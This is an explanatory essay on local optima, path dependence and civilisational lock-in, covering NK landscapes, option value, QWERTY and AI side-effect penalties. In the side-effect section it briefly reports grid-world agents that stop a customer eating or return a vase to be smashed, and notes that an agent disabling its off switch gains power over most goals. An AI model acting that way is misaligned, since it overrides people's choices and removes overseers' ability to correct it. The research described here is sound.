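# Local minima and the permanent loss of options as a risk from AI systems

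## What is a local optimum, and what is a possibility space?

A local optimum is a state that is better than every state one small change away, though perhaps not the best overall. The idea comes from optimisation, the part of mathematics and computer science concerned with finding the best answer among many. Procedures that improve an answer step by step often stop at a local optimum. Similarly, a civilisation, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system on which it depends, might settle into a mediocre arrangement and then lose the means of leaving it.

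Most work on this risk uses the term "lock-in", which roughly means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, though authors define it differently. "Local minima and the permanent loss of options" is not an established technical term, but the language of optimisation is more exact. It also makes it easier to distinguish two claims that people often confuse, that a society is worse off than it could be and that it can no longer reach the better state.

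### Scores, neighbours and climbing

*Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014) defines a landscape as a set of possible states, a rule that determines which states are neighbours, and a function that gives each state a score. If the states are strings of 0s and 1s, for example, two strings are usually neighbours when they differ in a single digit.

Local search starts from some state, moves to a neighbouring state with a higher score, and repeats until no neighbour scores higher. The state where it stops is a local optimum. The global optimum is the state with the highest score of all. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a given process comes to rest there.

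A local optimum can be a local maximum or a local minimum, which are the same idea with the sign reversed. Multiplying every score by −1 turns scores into costs, peaks into pits, and climbing into descending, but leaves the neighbours and basins unchanged. Biologists usually maximise fitness, so they talk about peaks, while machine-learning researchers usually minimise an error and talk about local minima.

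### Three yes/no choices

Suppose a workshop has to decide whether to replace its machines, retrain its staff and change its suppliers. Each decision is recorded as 0 if the workshop keeps the old arrangement and 1 if it adopts the new one. This gives eight possible states, from 000 (nothing changed) to 111 (everything changed), and any partial conversion is worse than both.

| State | Score | Scores of its three neighbours | Where the steepest climb ends |
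|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 000 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 4 | 6, 5, 5 | 000 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 5 | 4, 4, 10 | 111 |
| 111 | 10 | 5, 5, 5 | 111 |

From 000, any single change lowers the workshop's score from 6 to 4. A second change raises it to 5, which is still below the starting score, and a third raises it to 10. A manager who approves only immediate improvements will never make the first change, so 000 is a local optimum and 111 is the global one.

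If the workshop always takes the best single change available, the eight states split into two basins of four. The three states with one 1 lead to 000, and the three states with two 1s lead to 111.

That split depends on the climbing rule as well as on the scores. Ochoa and colleagues distinguish the steepest climb from a looser rule that picks a neighbour at random and accepts it if it is any improvement. Neither rule lets the workshop leave 000. At 100 every neighbour is an improvement, so the looser rule takes the workshop back to 000 one time in three and to a state with two 1s two times in three. From a state with two 1s, the only way up is to 111.

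Whether a state is a local optimum also depends on which states count as its neighbours. If the workshop could make all three changes over one weekend, 111 would be a neighbour of 000, and 000 would no longer be a local optimum. Making only two changes at once would not help, since 5 is less than 6.

### Why interacting choices create many peaks

The workshop's problem is difficult because the choices interact. New machines alone subtract 2 points, but they add 1 point if one of the other changes is already in place and 5 points if both are. If each choice had added or subtracted a fixed amount regardless of the others, the manager could have settled them one at a time, and every climb would have ended at the global optimum.

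Geneticists have a precise version of this condition. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that a landscape can have more than one peak only if, for some pair of changes, each is helpful or harmful depending on whether the other has been made. Machines and training are such a pair. With the old suppliers still in place, either change alone lowers the score, but adding the second then raises it.

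In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators built the NK model, in which a researcher can adjust how much choices interact. Each state consists of N yes/no choices. Each choice contributes a random amount that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K others, and the state's score is the average of these contributions. With K = 0 the choices are independent and there is one peak. With K = N − 1 every contribution depends on every choice, so changing one choice redraws all the contributions, and the scores of neighbouring states are unrelated.

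Ochoa and colleagues searched all 262,144 states of such landscapes with N = 18 and averaged the results over 30 random landscapes for each value of K. They found about 43 local optima at K = 2, about 1,669 at K = 8, and 13,801 at K = 17, where the landscape is fully random.

The last of these figures almost exactly matches the theoretical prediction. On a fully random landscape, a state and its N neighbours are all equally likely to have the highest score among them, so the state is a local optimum with probability 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N states, so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1). For N = 10, that is 1,024/11, or about 93.

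Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, derived this formula and also considered searches that can make larger moves. When a search over 10 choices can change up to two at a time, each state has 55 neighbours instead of 10, and the expected number of optima drops from 93 to about 18. They also found that on a random landscape the steepest climb lasts fewer than two steps on average, and that a climber can reach only a tiny fraction of the optima from any one starting point.

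A fully random landscape is a worst case. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, call it "bizarre" to suppose that each mutation gives an organism a completely new fitness. In landscapes with some structure, similar states tend to have similar scores, and a climber has better prospects. Ochoa and colleagues found that higher peaks have larger basins, with a rank correlation above 0.8 at every K they tried. A climb from a random start is therefore more likely to end at a good peak than at a poor one. But the basin of the highest peak shrinks roughly exponentially as K rises.

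Knowing that something is at a local optimum therefore tells us little about how good it is. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) mentions a large evolution experiment in which only 74 of 514 local optima had high fitness. The paper also proves that when K grows in proportion to N, the number of nearly-best states grows exponentially, and that these states can be as different as two random strings, disagreeing on about half of all choices. Close enough to the maximum, moving from one such state to another takes either a very large jump or a temporary loss of fitness. At a given lower level of fitness, routes of modest steps can stay at or above that level, provided K is a small enough share of N.

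### Wright's landscape

The picture of peaks and valleys goes back to a 1932 paper by the American geneticist Sewall Wright. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, it came about because Wright was to speak at a genetics congress organised by his mentor, E. M. East, who feared that biologists would miss the point of Wright's mathematics without pictures.

Wright calculated that, even on the low estimates of the day, the possible combinations of genes far outnumbered the particles in the universe, so a species could only ever occupy a minute part of that space. He drew the space as a contour map and wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while higher peaks might lie beyond the valleys. For him, the central problem of evolution was how a species gets from a lower peak to a higher one. He proposed that species break up into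 small local groups, in which chance can move the genes away from the current peak. Occasionally one group drifts to the foot of a higher peak, climbs it and spreads. When Pigliucci wrote, more than seventy years later, biologists had still not settled how often this happens.

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, thought Wright had the geometry wrong. In a space with many dimensions, a state must be higher than all of its many neighbours to be a peak, so Fisher expected nearly every state to have at least one higher neighbour. Pahujani and Krug point out that, by the formula for random landscapes, both men were right. As N grows, the chance that a given state is a peak, 1/(N + 1), falls towards zero, while the number of peaks, 2^N/(N + 1), grows without limit.

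Pigliucci himself considers the metaphor deeply flawed. Wright admitted that an accurate version of his map would need about 9,000 dimensions, and hills drawn on paper are a poor guide to a space like that. Later work by the theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets suggests that with so many directions available, there may be a way round the valley and so perhaps no need to cross it. Similarly, a drawing of a society on a low hill with a higher one in the distance leaves out most of the directions in which the society could move.

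### Possibility space and path dependence

A possibility space is the set of futures still reachable from the present state with more than negligible probability. It differs from a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting states that lead to the same outcome.

If the manager of the workshop at 000 accepts only improvements, the workshop's possibility space contains only 000. If instead single changes are proposed at random and the manager mistakenly approves harmful ones 1 percent of the time, 111 comes within reach, even though the scores are the same. The workshop gets there after about 155 proposals on average, but the chance of arriving within the first ten is only about 4 percent. Whether 111 belongs in the possibility space therefore depends on how far ahead one looks and what probability one treats as negligible.

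Suppose next that the only alternative supplier goes out of business. The third choice is now stuck at 0, so four of the eight states, including 111, are permanently out of reach. The best remaining score is 6.

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. For example, two identical workshops have both bought new machines and so stand at 100. Both managers accept any improvement. In one workshop, the first proposal is to sell the machines again, and the workshop returns to 000 and stays there. In the other, the first proposal is to retrain the staff, and from there the workshop goes on to 111. The workshops end 4 points apart only because a different proposal came first in each. Path dependence is not always harmful. If both peaks had scored 10, the order of proposals would still have determined which peak each workshop reached,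 but neither would have been worse off.

### Inferior and inescapable

A state is inferior if some distant alternative scores higher, and inescapable if distant alternatives can no longer be reached. A state can have either property without the other.

A tenant in a damp flat whose lease runs out next month is in an inferior state but can leave it. The same is true of the workshop at 000 whose manager sometimes makes mistakes. A workshop that has reached 111 and signs contracts forbidding any further change is in an inescapable state but not an inferior one, because the seven other states it has permanently given up were all worse. The workshop at 000 that lost its alternative supplier is in a state that is both inferior and inescapable, because a better state exists in principle but the workshop can no longer reach it.

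*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that science has settled in a local optimum. It claims both that better frameworks exist and that they are "inaccessible via incremental refinement". These claims need different evidence. The first needs a comparison with the alternative, which is hard to make if nobody has worked the alternative out. The second needs an account of which moves are available. Mabrok's wording rules out only small moves, and he allows that a sudden jump could still succeed.

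Pahujani and Krug describe a study of nine positions in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli* under pressure from an antibiotic. The fitness landscape had a great many peaks but was highly accessible, so its many local optima did not mean that the bacteria would get stuck on a poor one.

They also describe a study of the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifteen mutations separate the spike protein of the original Wuhan strain from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant, and they could occur one at a time in about 1.3 trillion different orders. Researchers scored the intermediate forms by how tightly the protein binds to human cells and found that none of those orders tightened binding at every step. By that measure Omicron was out of reach, but it evolved and spread around the world. The researchers attribute the variant's success to evading people's immune defences, and say that binding strength was the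 wrong score to use.

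## How does a trapped civilisation differ from an optimiser stuck at a poor answer?

An engineer whose search is stuck at a poor local optimum has several standard ways to escape it. Most of them rely on things a civilisation lacks, such as spare copies of itself, a way to return to the start, and a fixed measure of success.

### What an engineer would try

The simplest remedy for a stuck optimiser is to start again from a random point. Half of the workshop's eight states lead to the best one, 111, so ten steepest climbs from random starts have a 99.9 percent chance of finding it at least once, and the failed climbs use only computing time. A civilisation cannot return to a random start. A revolution or a new constitution can change many things at once, which amounts to a long jump on the landscape, but the population, its debts and its memories carry over.

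Engineers also run many copies of a search side by side and keep the best result. Sewall Wright thought evolution did something similar with small local groups, and countries resemble such copies when they try different taxes or school systems. This works as long as the copies differ, the others can imitate the successful ones, and a disaster in one doesn't destroy the rest, but a large nuclear war would harm every country at once.

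A third remedy is to add randomness. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) took the idea from the way solids settle as they cool. In the usual version, the search always accepts a change that improves the answer, and accepts one that worsens it by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the engineer gradually lowers. At T = 1, the search accepts 13.5 percent of changes that worsen the answer by 2. At T = 0.5, it accepts 1.8 percent of them.

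A loss of 2 keeps the workshop at 000. If proposals arrive at random, the workshop reaches 111 after an average of about 19 proposals at T = 1 and about 94 at T = 0.5. But a high temperature also makes good states harder to keep. A workshop at 111 would accept a ruinous 5-point loss about once in every 150 proposals at T = 1, but only about once in 22,000 at T = 0.5. The engineer therefore starts at a high temperature and cools slowly. With slow enough cooling, the search almost certainly ends at the global optimum, though on hard problems this usually takes longer than checking every state.

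A society can do something like this by tolerating experiments that will probably fail. But people have to live through the bad intermediate states, which last a fraction of a second in a computer.

Finally, an engineer can compare the result with an outside benchmark, such as a better answer that someone else has found. Countries can compare themselves with their neighbours. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier". A civilisation that covers the whole planet under one system has no neighbours. It can still compare itself with its past or with imagined alternatives, but the past had different technology and nobody has lived in the alternatives.

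### One run, on ground that moves

Each of these remedies assumes that the search can continue after a mistake. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns from rewards by trial and error, makes the same assumption. It usually assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every error.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption and gave the agent no restarts. They studied agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that trying some course of action once more would bring the highest rewards for ever, so it has to keep trying everything. If one of the things it tries has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving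 is at most 37 percent after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that, unless the real environment offers near-maximal rewards for ever, the agent will with probability 1 either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, which they count as incapacitation.

The advice to accept occasional losses is therefore dangerous where some losses are permanent. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designers must trust it to avoid disasters. A country can sometimes learn from another that has already tried something, but humanity as a whole has no such mentor.

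The scores in the workshop example stay fixed during the search, but in a society the search itself changes them. Suppose that each year at 000 gives the staff more practice with the old methods and adds 0.1 to that state's score. After ten years 000 scores 7, so the first change lowers the score by 3 points instead of 2, and the chance of accepting it at T = 1 has fallen from 13.5 to 5 percent. Changes in the scores can also free a society. If someone invents a machine that works well with the old suppliers and untrained staff, the score of 100 might rise from 4 to 8, and 000 would no longer be a peak.

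The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares history with a ball that rolls over uneven ground and settles in a valley. The comparison holds only if the ground stops moving. MacAskill thinks it might, because advanced technology could remove many of the usual causes of upheaval.

Another difference is that people can deliberately prevent a change. Suppose the workshop's manager takes a secret commission from the old supplier. The manager might then turn down a change that would benefit everyone else, and might also make it impossible, for instance by telling the alternative supplier to stop calling. Similarly, rulers who benefit from a poor arrangement can ban the groups that would organise a change or cut off contact with other countries. A society in this position may not be at a local optimum in the ordinary sense, because a single small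 step could make most people better off. It stays where it is because the people who would have to take that step do not want to.

### Judging a trap from inside

One fixed list of scores applied to the workshop's eight states. But people learn much of what they value from the society they grow up in, so a civilisation that had taken a different path would probably judge the result by different standards.

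Reinforcement learning theory has a small version of this problem. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent caught in a trap meets this standard, since no other behaviour would do better there. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, recommends taking the standard "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

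A stricter standard, called regret, compares the rewards an agent has collected with those it could have collected from the beginning. A trapped agent does badly by this measure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that no agent can make its average regret shrink towards zero in every environment, though an agent may manage this where it can always recover from its mistakes. But the comparison depends on using the same rewards before and after the agent is trapped. If the trap also changed the agent's rewards so that it liked being there, its regret by the new rewards could be zero.

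Something similar could happen to a society. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation that survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord distinguishes between dystopias that none, some, or most of the inhabitants want. MacAskill thinks that a future dictatorship would probably have widespread support, because its rulers could design the next generation, whether human or artificial, to approve of them. The rulers would then not need to watch or coerce anyone.

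A moral realist, who thinks that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes, can say that the state of a trapped civilisation is worse even if everyone inside approves of it. A whole society can be wrong about what is good, just as it can be wrong about the age of the Earth. It is harder for the realist to explain how anyone inside would find out. Finnveden and colleagues mention the hopeful possibility that, if some form of moral realism is true, institutions that think hard enough about philosophy might reach similar conclusions from very different starting points. In that case only institutions that refused to investigate would stay wrong.

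An anti-realist, who thinks there are no moral facts independent of what anyone values, has to judge a trapped society by somebody's values. We can say the society is worse by our present values, and we have every reason to act on those, but its inhabitants can say the same about us. Some anti-realists conclude that the two societies are merely different. Others ask what the inhabitants would value if they knew more, thought longer and had seen the alternatives. If they would then reject their society, it is worse by a standard that is in some sense their own.

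That answer works less well if the results of reflection also depend on the path. MacAskill's example is someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting this. Further reflection might never change such a preference, and people who start with different preferences of this kind could reflect indefinitely without agreeing.

Whichever side is right, approval is only evidence in a society's favour if the inhabitants could have disapproved. If the rulers would have produced a contented population under any system, contentment is equally likely whether the system is good or bad, so an observer learns nothing from it. Our own society also has trouble passing this test, because schools, families and governments everywhere try to pass on approval of existing arrangements. They succeed only partly, so we can still learn something from disagreement.

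### How long is permanent?

People often call a trap permanent when they mean that it would last a very long time. It is more exact to give the escape rate, which is the probability of leaving in any one year. If the rate is constant, the expected stay is 1 divided by the rate, in years, and the chance of still being trapped after n years is (1 − rate)^n.

| Chance of leaving each year | Expected stay | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
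|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 90.5% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% |

By this measure, even a terrible regime with a 1 percent annual escape rate is temporary, although several generations might live and die under it. Finnveden and colleagues call a lock-in of values "permanent" only if it lasts until the end of the civilisation, but they are also concerned about any that lasts for millions of years. A state needs an annual escape rate of about 1 in 10 million to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 1 million years.

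A regime's survival so far is weak evidence about its escape rate. Suppose a regime is equally likely to have an escape rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million per year. If it lasts a century, the probability that it is the more durable kind rises only from 50 to 73 percent. Observers would have to live with it for several hundred years before they could be confident.

Finnveden and colleagues also point out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. With a 0.1 percent chance each year, it has a 63 percent chance of entering within 1,000 years. If its chance of leaving is 1 in 1 million a year, it will spend about 99.9 percent of its time in the stable state over the very long run.

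In practice the escape rate can change over time, so a rate measured early on may not predict the chance of escaping later. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period. It then has a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

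### What an open option is worth

When a decision cannot be reversed, the ability to postpone it is valuable in itself. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked this out in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that a government can either preserve or turn into farmland. Preserving the forest now lets the government choose again later, which it cannot do after clearing it.

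Suppose someone must choose between two irreversible plans. Plan A will turn out to be worth either 100 or 20, with equal odds, and plan B is certainly worth 55. If they have to commit now, they should choose A, which is worth 60 on average. But if they can wait, and waiting lowers the value of either plan by 5 but reveals what A is worth, they can choose A when it is the 100 version and B otherwise. That averages 77.5, or 72.5 after subtracting the loss from waiting, which is 12.5 more than committing now.

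The gain depends on the choice being irreversible. If the person could start with A and switch to B without losing anything once they learned that A was poor, starting immediately would yield the full 77.5.

Waiting is worse than choosing A immediately if the delay lowers the payoff by more than 17.5, if nobody learns anything in the meantime, or if the new information could not change the decision, as when A is worth either 100 or 60 and so beats B either way. Unreliable information may not justify the delay either. If a test correctly identifies the kind of A only two times in three, a delay that lowers the payoff by 5 is slightly worse than choosing A immediately. An option can also disappear during the delay. In the example, waiting is worse if there is more than a 56 percent chance that A will no longer be available.

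The OECD gives climate change as an example of a difficult case. Delay avoids spending money that nobody can recover, and science may improve in the meantime, but the planet continues to warm. Acting and waiting are both partly irreversible, so "keep the options open" does not by itself favour either. The chapter also shows that if clearing the forest might turn out to be the better choice, waiting is better than promising to preserve it for ever, because a permanent ban on an irreversible step also gives up an option.

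Economists have few measurements of this value. The OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the price respondents put on giving up the chance to learn more was over 75 percent of their average willingness to pay. We can infer little from either study about a choice facing a whole civilisation, where the probabilities are mostly guesses.

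### Counting the options that an action destroys

AI researchers have tried to write a concern for lost options into agents' objectives. They usually worry that a designer will give an agent a slightly wrong goal and the agent will do something irreversible before anyone corrects it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with the reachability of one state from another. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get there, 0 if it cannot, and optionally lower the longer the journey takes. The penalty for an action is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with what the agent could have reached from some baseline:

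penalty = (1/number of states) × Σ max(reachability from baseline − reachability now, 0)

In the workshop example, losing the only alternative supplier puts four of the eight arrangements out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5, ignoring travel time. A workshop that has reached 111 and signs contracts forbidding any further change loses seven of the eight, so its penalty is 0.875. By this measure, the second workshop is worse off, although only the second still has the best arrangement. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about reaching some states much more than others and suggest weighting the states accordingly, but choosing the weights brings back the problem of whose values to use.

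The effect of this penalty also depends on the baseline, the state against which changes are measured. Krakovna and colleagues tested simple agents in small grid worlds. In a sushi restaurant, with the starting state as the baseline, an agent took a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. In another grid, the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. The agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been without the agent. The researchers avoided both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step.

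In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure an agent's ability to pursue goals instead of measuring states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. They hope that an agent that stays able to serve many arbitrary goals will usually stay able to serve the right one, even if nobody has specified it. In their grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effects. The method penalises increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue most goals.

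These experiments were very small, and Krakovna and colleagues note that computing exact relative reachability is impractical beyond grid worlds. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that both measures track what the agent can do and not what people can do. They propose measuring a person's power by the number of goals they could attain, on a logarithmic scale. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, and losing four of those goals leaves 2 bits. Their formula for adding up power across a population gives extra weight to people who have little power.

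A person with many attainable goals might still lose the ability to reconsider which to pursue. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that using an AI system can change what people believe and want, so a system that is unsure of a person's aims should also protect their ability to form new ones.

### Three accounts of lock-in

Reachability measures what an agent could do, which may differ from what it will do. The manager at 000 who accepts only improvements could reach all eight arrangements but will never move. Definitions of lock-in disagree about whether it depends on what could happen or what will happen.

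Finnveden and colleagues quote Ord's definition of lock-in, in which key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". Their own definition is based on a fall in uncertainty. Before some moment, it is notably uncertain how an important feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, so people living through a lock-in might not know that it had happened.

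MacAskill considers this the best definition available but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. The word suggests that something stays fixed, but a single event could shape the long-run future of a society that continues to change. Lock-in also has no sharp boundary with ordinary path dependence. MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily not have occurred, lasts for a meaningful fraction of the civilisation's life, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be.

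A ruler may be able to change course at any time but never do so. Under Ord's definition, whether that ruler's society is locked in depends on whose abilities count, because change is easy for the ruler and almost impossible for everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues reject the definition for this reason. Under theirs, the society is locked in once a well-informed observer could predict that the ruler will not change course. MacAskill considers such rulers a central case that any useful term should cover. The two later accounts handle this case better than Ord's.

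A society might have reflected on its values for centuries and be unlikely to change them, yet still listen to a good argument. It is not locked in on Ord's definition, because a good argument could change it. It probably is locked in on Finnveden and colleagues' definition, and they admit as a drawback that they cannot distinguish it from a society where someone rashly fixed a first guess for ever. In MacAskill's terms, its outcome was path-dependent, though possibly for the better, if it could easily have ended up with other values, but not if it would have reached the same ones from almost any starting point. Ord's definition comes closest to what most people would want to say about this society.

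A definition based on uncertainty is still the easiest to apply to both cases, if we also ask what would make the society change. The reflective society and the rash one might each have a 1 in 1 million chance of escaping per year. The reflective society's chance is low because good new arguments have become rare, but it would probably act on one if it appeared. The rash society wouldn't change in response to the same argument. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

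## Have societies and technologies been stuck before, and what freed them?

The workshop had one manager and one list of scores, but a society consists of many people who want different things, and nobody chooses its overall state. It may therefore have no single score to improve. Economists expect such a group to settle at an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. An equilibrium can be stable even if it is bad for everyone in it.

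### Many climbers

Suppose two firms exchange documents and each must choose between an old format and a new one. A firm that keeps the old format gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other does. A firm that switches gets 4 if the other also switches and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Other firm keeps | Other firm switches |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from keeping | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff from switching | 0 | 4 |

If a firm thinks the other will switch with probability p, switching is worth 4p on average. That is more than the 3 it gets from keeping the old format only if p is above 75 percent. A firm that puts the chance at 70 percent expects 2.8 from switching, so it keeps the old format. If both firms reason this way, each gets 3 when each could have had 4 if both had switched, although neither has miscalculated.

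Adding the two payoffs gives the four possible states totals of 6, 3, 3 and 8, so the old format is a local optimum, much like the workshop's 000. In other games, players can get stuck at a point that is not a local optimum of their total score. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake. If both hold back, they earn 3 each, and if both overfish, they earn 1 each. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. When both overfish, their total is 2, and either crew could raise it to 4 by holding back. Neither will, because its own earnings would drop from 1 to 0.

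The two problems also have different solutions. The firms only need to agree to switch on the same day, or a government could promise to raise the payoff of any firm that switches alone to slightly more than 3. Both firms would then switch, and the government would never have to pay. The crews need someone to enforce their agreement, because each gains by breaking it.

Without an agreement or a guarantee, people predict what others will do largely from how others have acted before. The economic historian Paul David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives this as one reason why institutions depend on their past. Shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge, but the same expectations can keep them in an old arrangement after a better one appears.

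### How a small lead can last

The Pólya urn, an experiment with coloured balls, shows how chance can determine which arrangement people expect. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

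Early draws matter most. If the first three are red, red has a 94 percent chance of ending up with the larger share. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, three red draws in a row raise red's share only from 50 to about 50.15 percent.

In this urn, a colour's chance of gaining a ball equals its share. Suppose instead that the chance rises faster than the share, so that two red balls and one blue give red a 4 in 5 chance instead of 2 in 3. One colour's share will then almost certainly approach 100 percent, though nobody can predict which colour's. The economist W. Brian Arthur and two colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind.

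Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, applied the idea to technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, a survey by Douglas Puffert, gives a simple numerical example. At the start, half of all adopters value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each technology's value rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it.

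Once technology A leads technology B by more than 20 adoptions, even people who prefer B do better with A, so B gains no more users. If people who prefer A and people who prefer B arrive in random order, one of the technologies reaches that lead after about 441 adoptions on average. If the first ten adopters all prefer A, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 74 percent.

The outcome also becomes harder to reverse over time. A subsidy of 3 is enough to bring people who prefer B back to it when A leads by 40, but not when A leads by 100, because A is then worth 8 more to them than B.

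Neither technology in this case is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case where B is better in the long run. A starts at a value of 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but rises by 3. Every newcomer who looks only at the present value chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody could profit by preventing this. Suppose one company owns B. If we count adopters in blocks of ten, the company would have to pay the first twenty about 90 in total to make B as attractive as A. It could then charge the next eighty up to 840 in total. Puffert replies that in the cases economists usually cite, people could not foresee how the payoffs would change. The company would need to know that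 B was going to improve and persuade investors that it would.

### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous supposed example of such a trap is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873.

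At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rivals were already selling machines without typebars, and some used a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But when touch typing arrived late in the decade, teachers taught it on QWERTY, Remington's layout. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned QWERTY too. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

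David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". The main evidence came from a rival keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard recovered the cost of retraining within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis described their search for a Navy report that compared QWERTY with Dvorak's keyboard. They got a copy from an organisation that promoted Dvorak's keyboard, after several major libraries had failed to find one. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and their speed rose by 75 percent, while 18 typists given extra training on QWERTY gained only 28 percent.

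But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. There is also evidence that Dvorak, who owned the patent and was then a naval officer, ran the experiment himself.

A better-controlled government test in the 1950s retrained ten typists on Dvorak's keyboard. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. The groups were small, but the result makes the Navy's ten-day figure hard to believe. Employers' reluctance to retrain typists also casts doubt on the figure. David points out that a firm has little reason to train staff who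 can take the skill elsewhere, but few typists would have left within ten days.

Dvorak's keyboard may still be somewhat better. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent, and Puffert reports that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. Someone who spends 100 hours retraining and then types 4 percent faster needs about 2,600 hours of typing to recover the time, or about 1,100 hours if they type 10 percent faster. Many people would reasonably decide not to switch, even though most computers now let them change the layout for free.

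Puffert agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis that switching would not pay, but thinks they never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They argue that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but they don't show that any did so when it mattered. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about as good a solution to the problems of 1873 as its designers could have found, but that those problems soon disappeared. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a choice can outlive its reason, but not that this does much harm.

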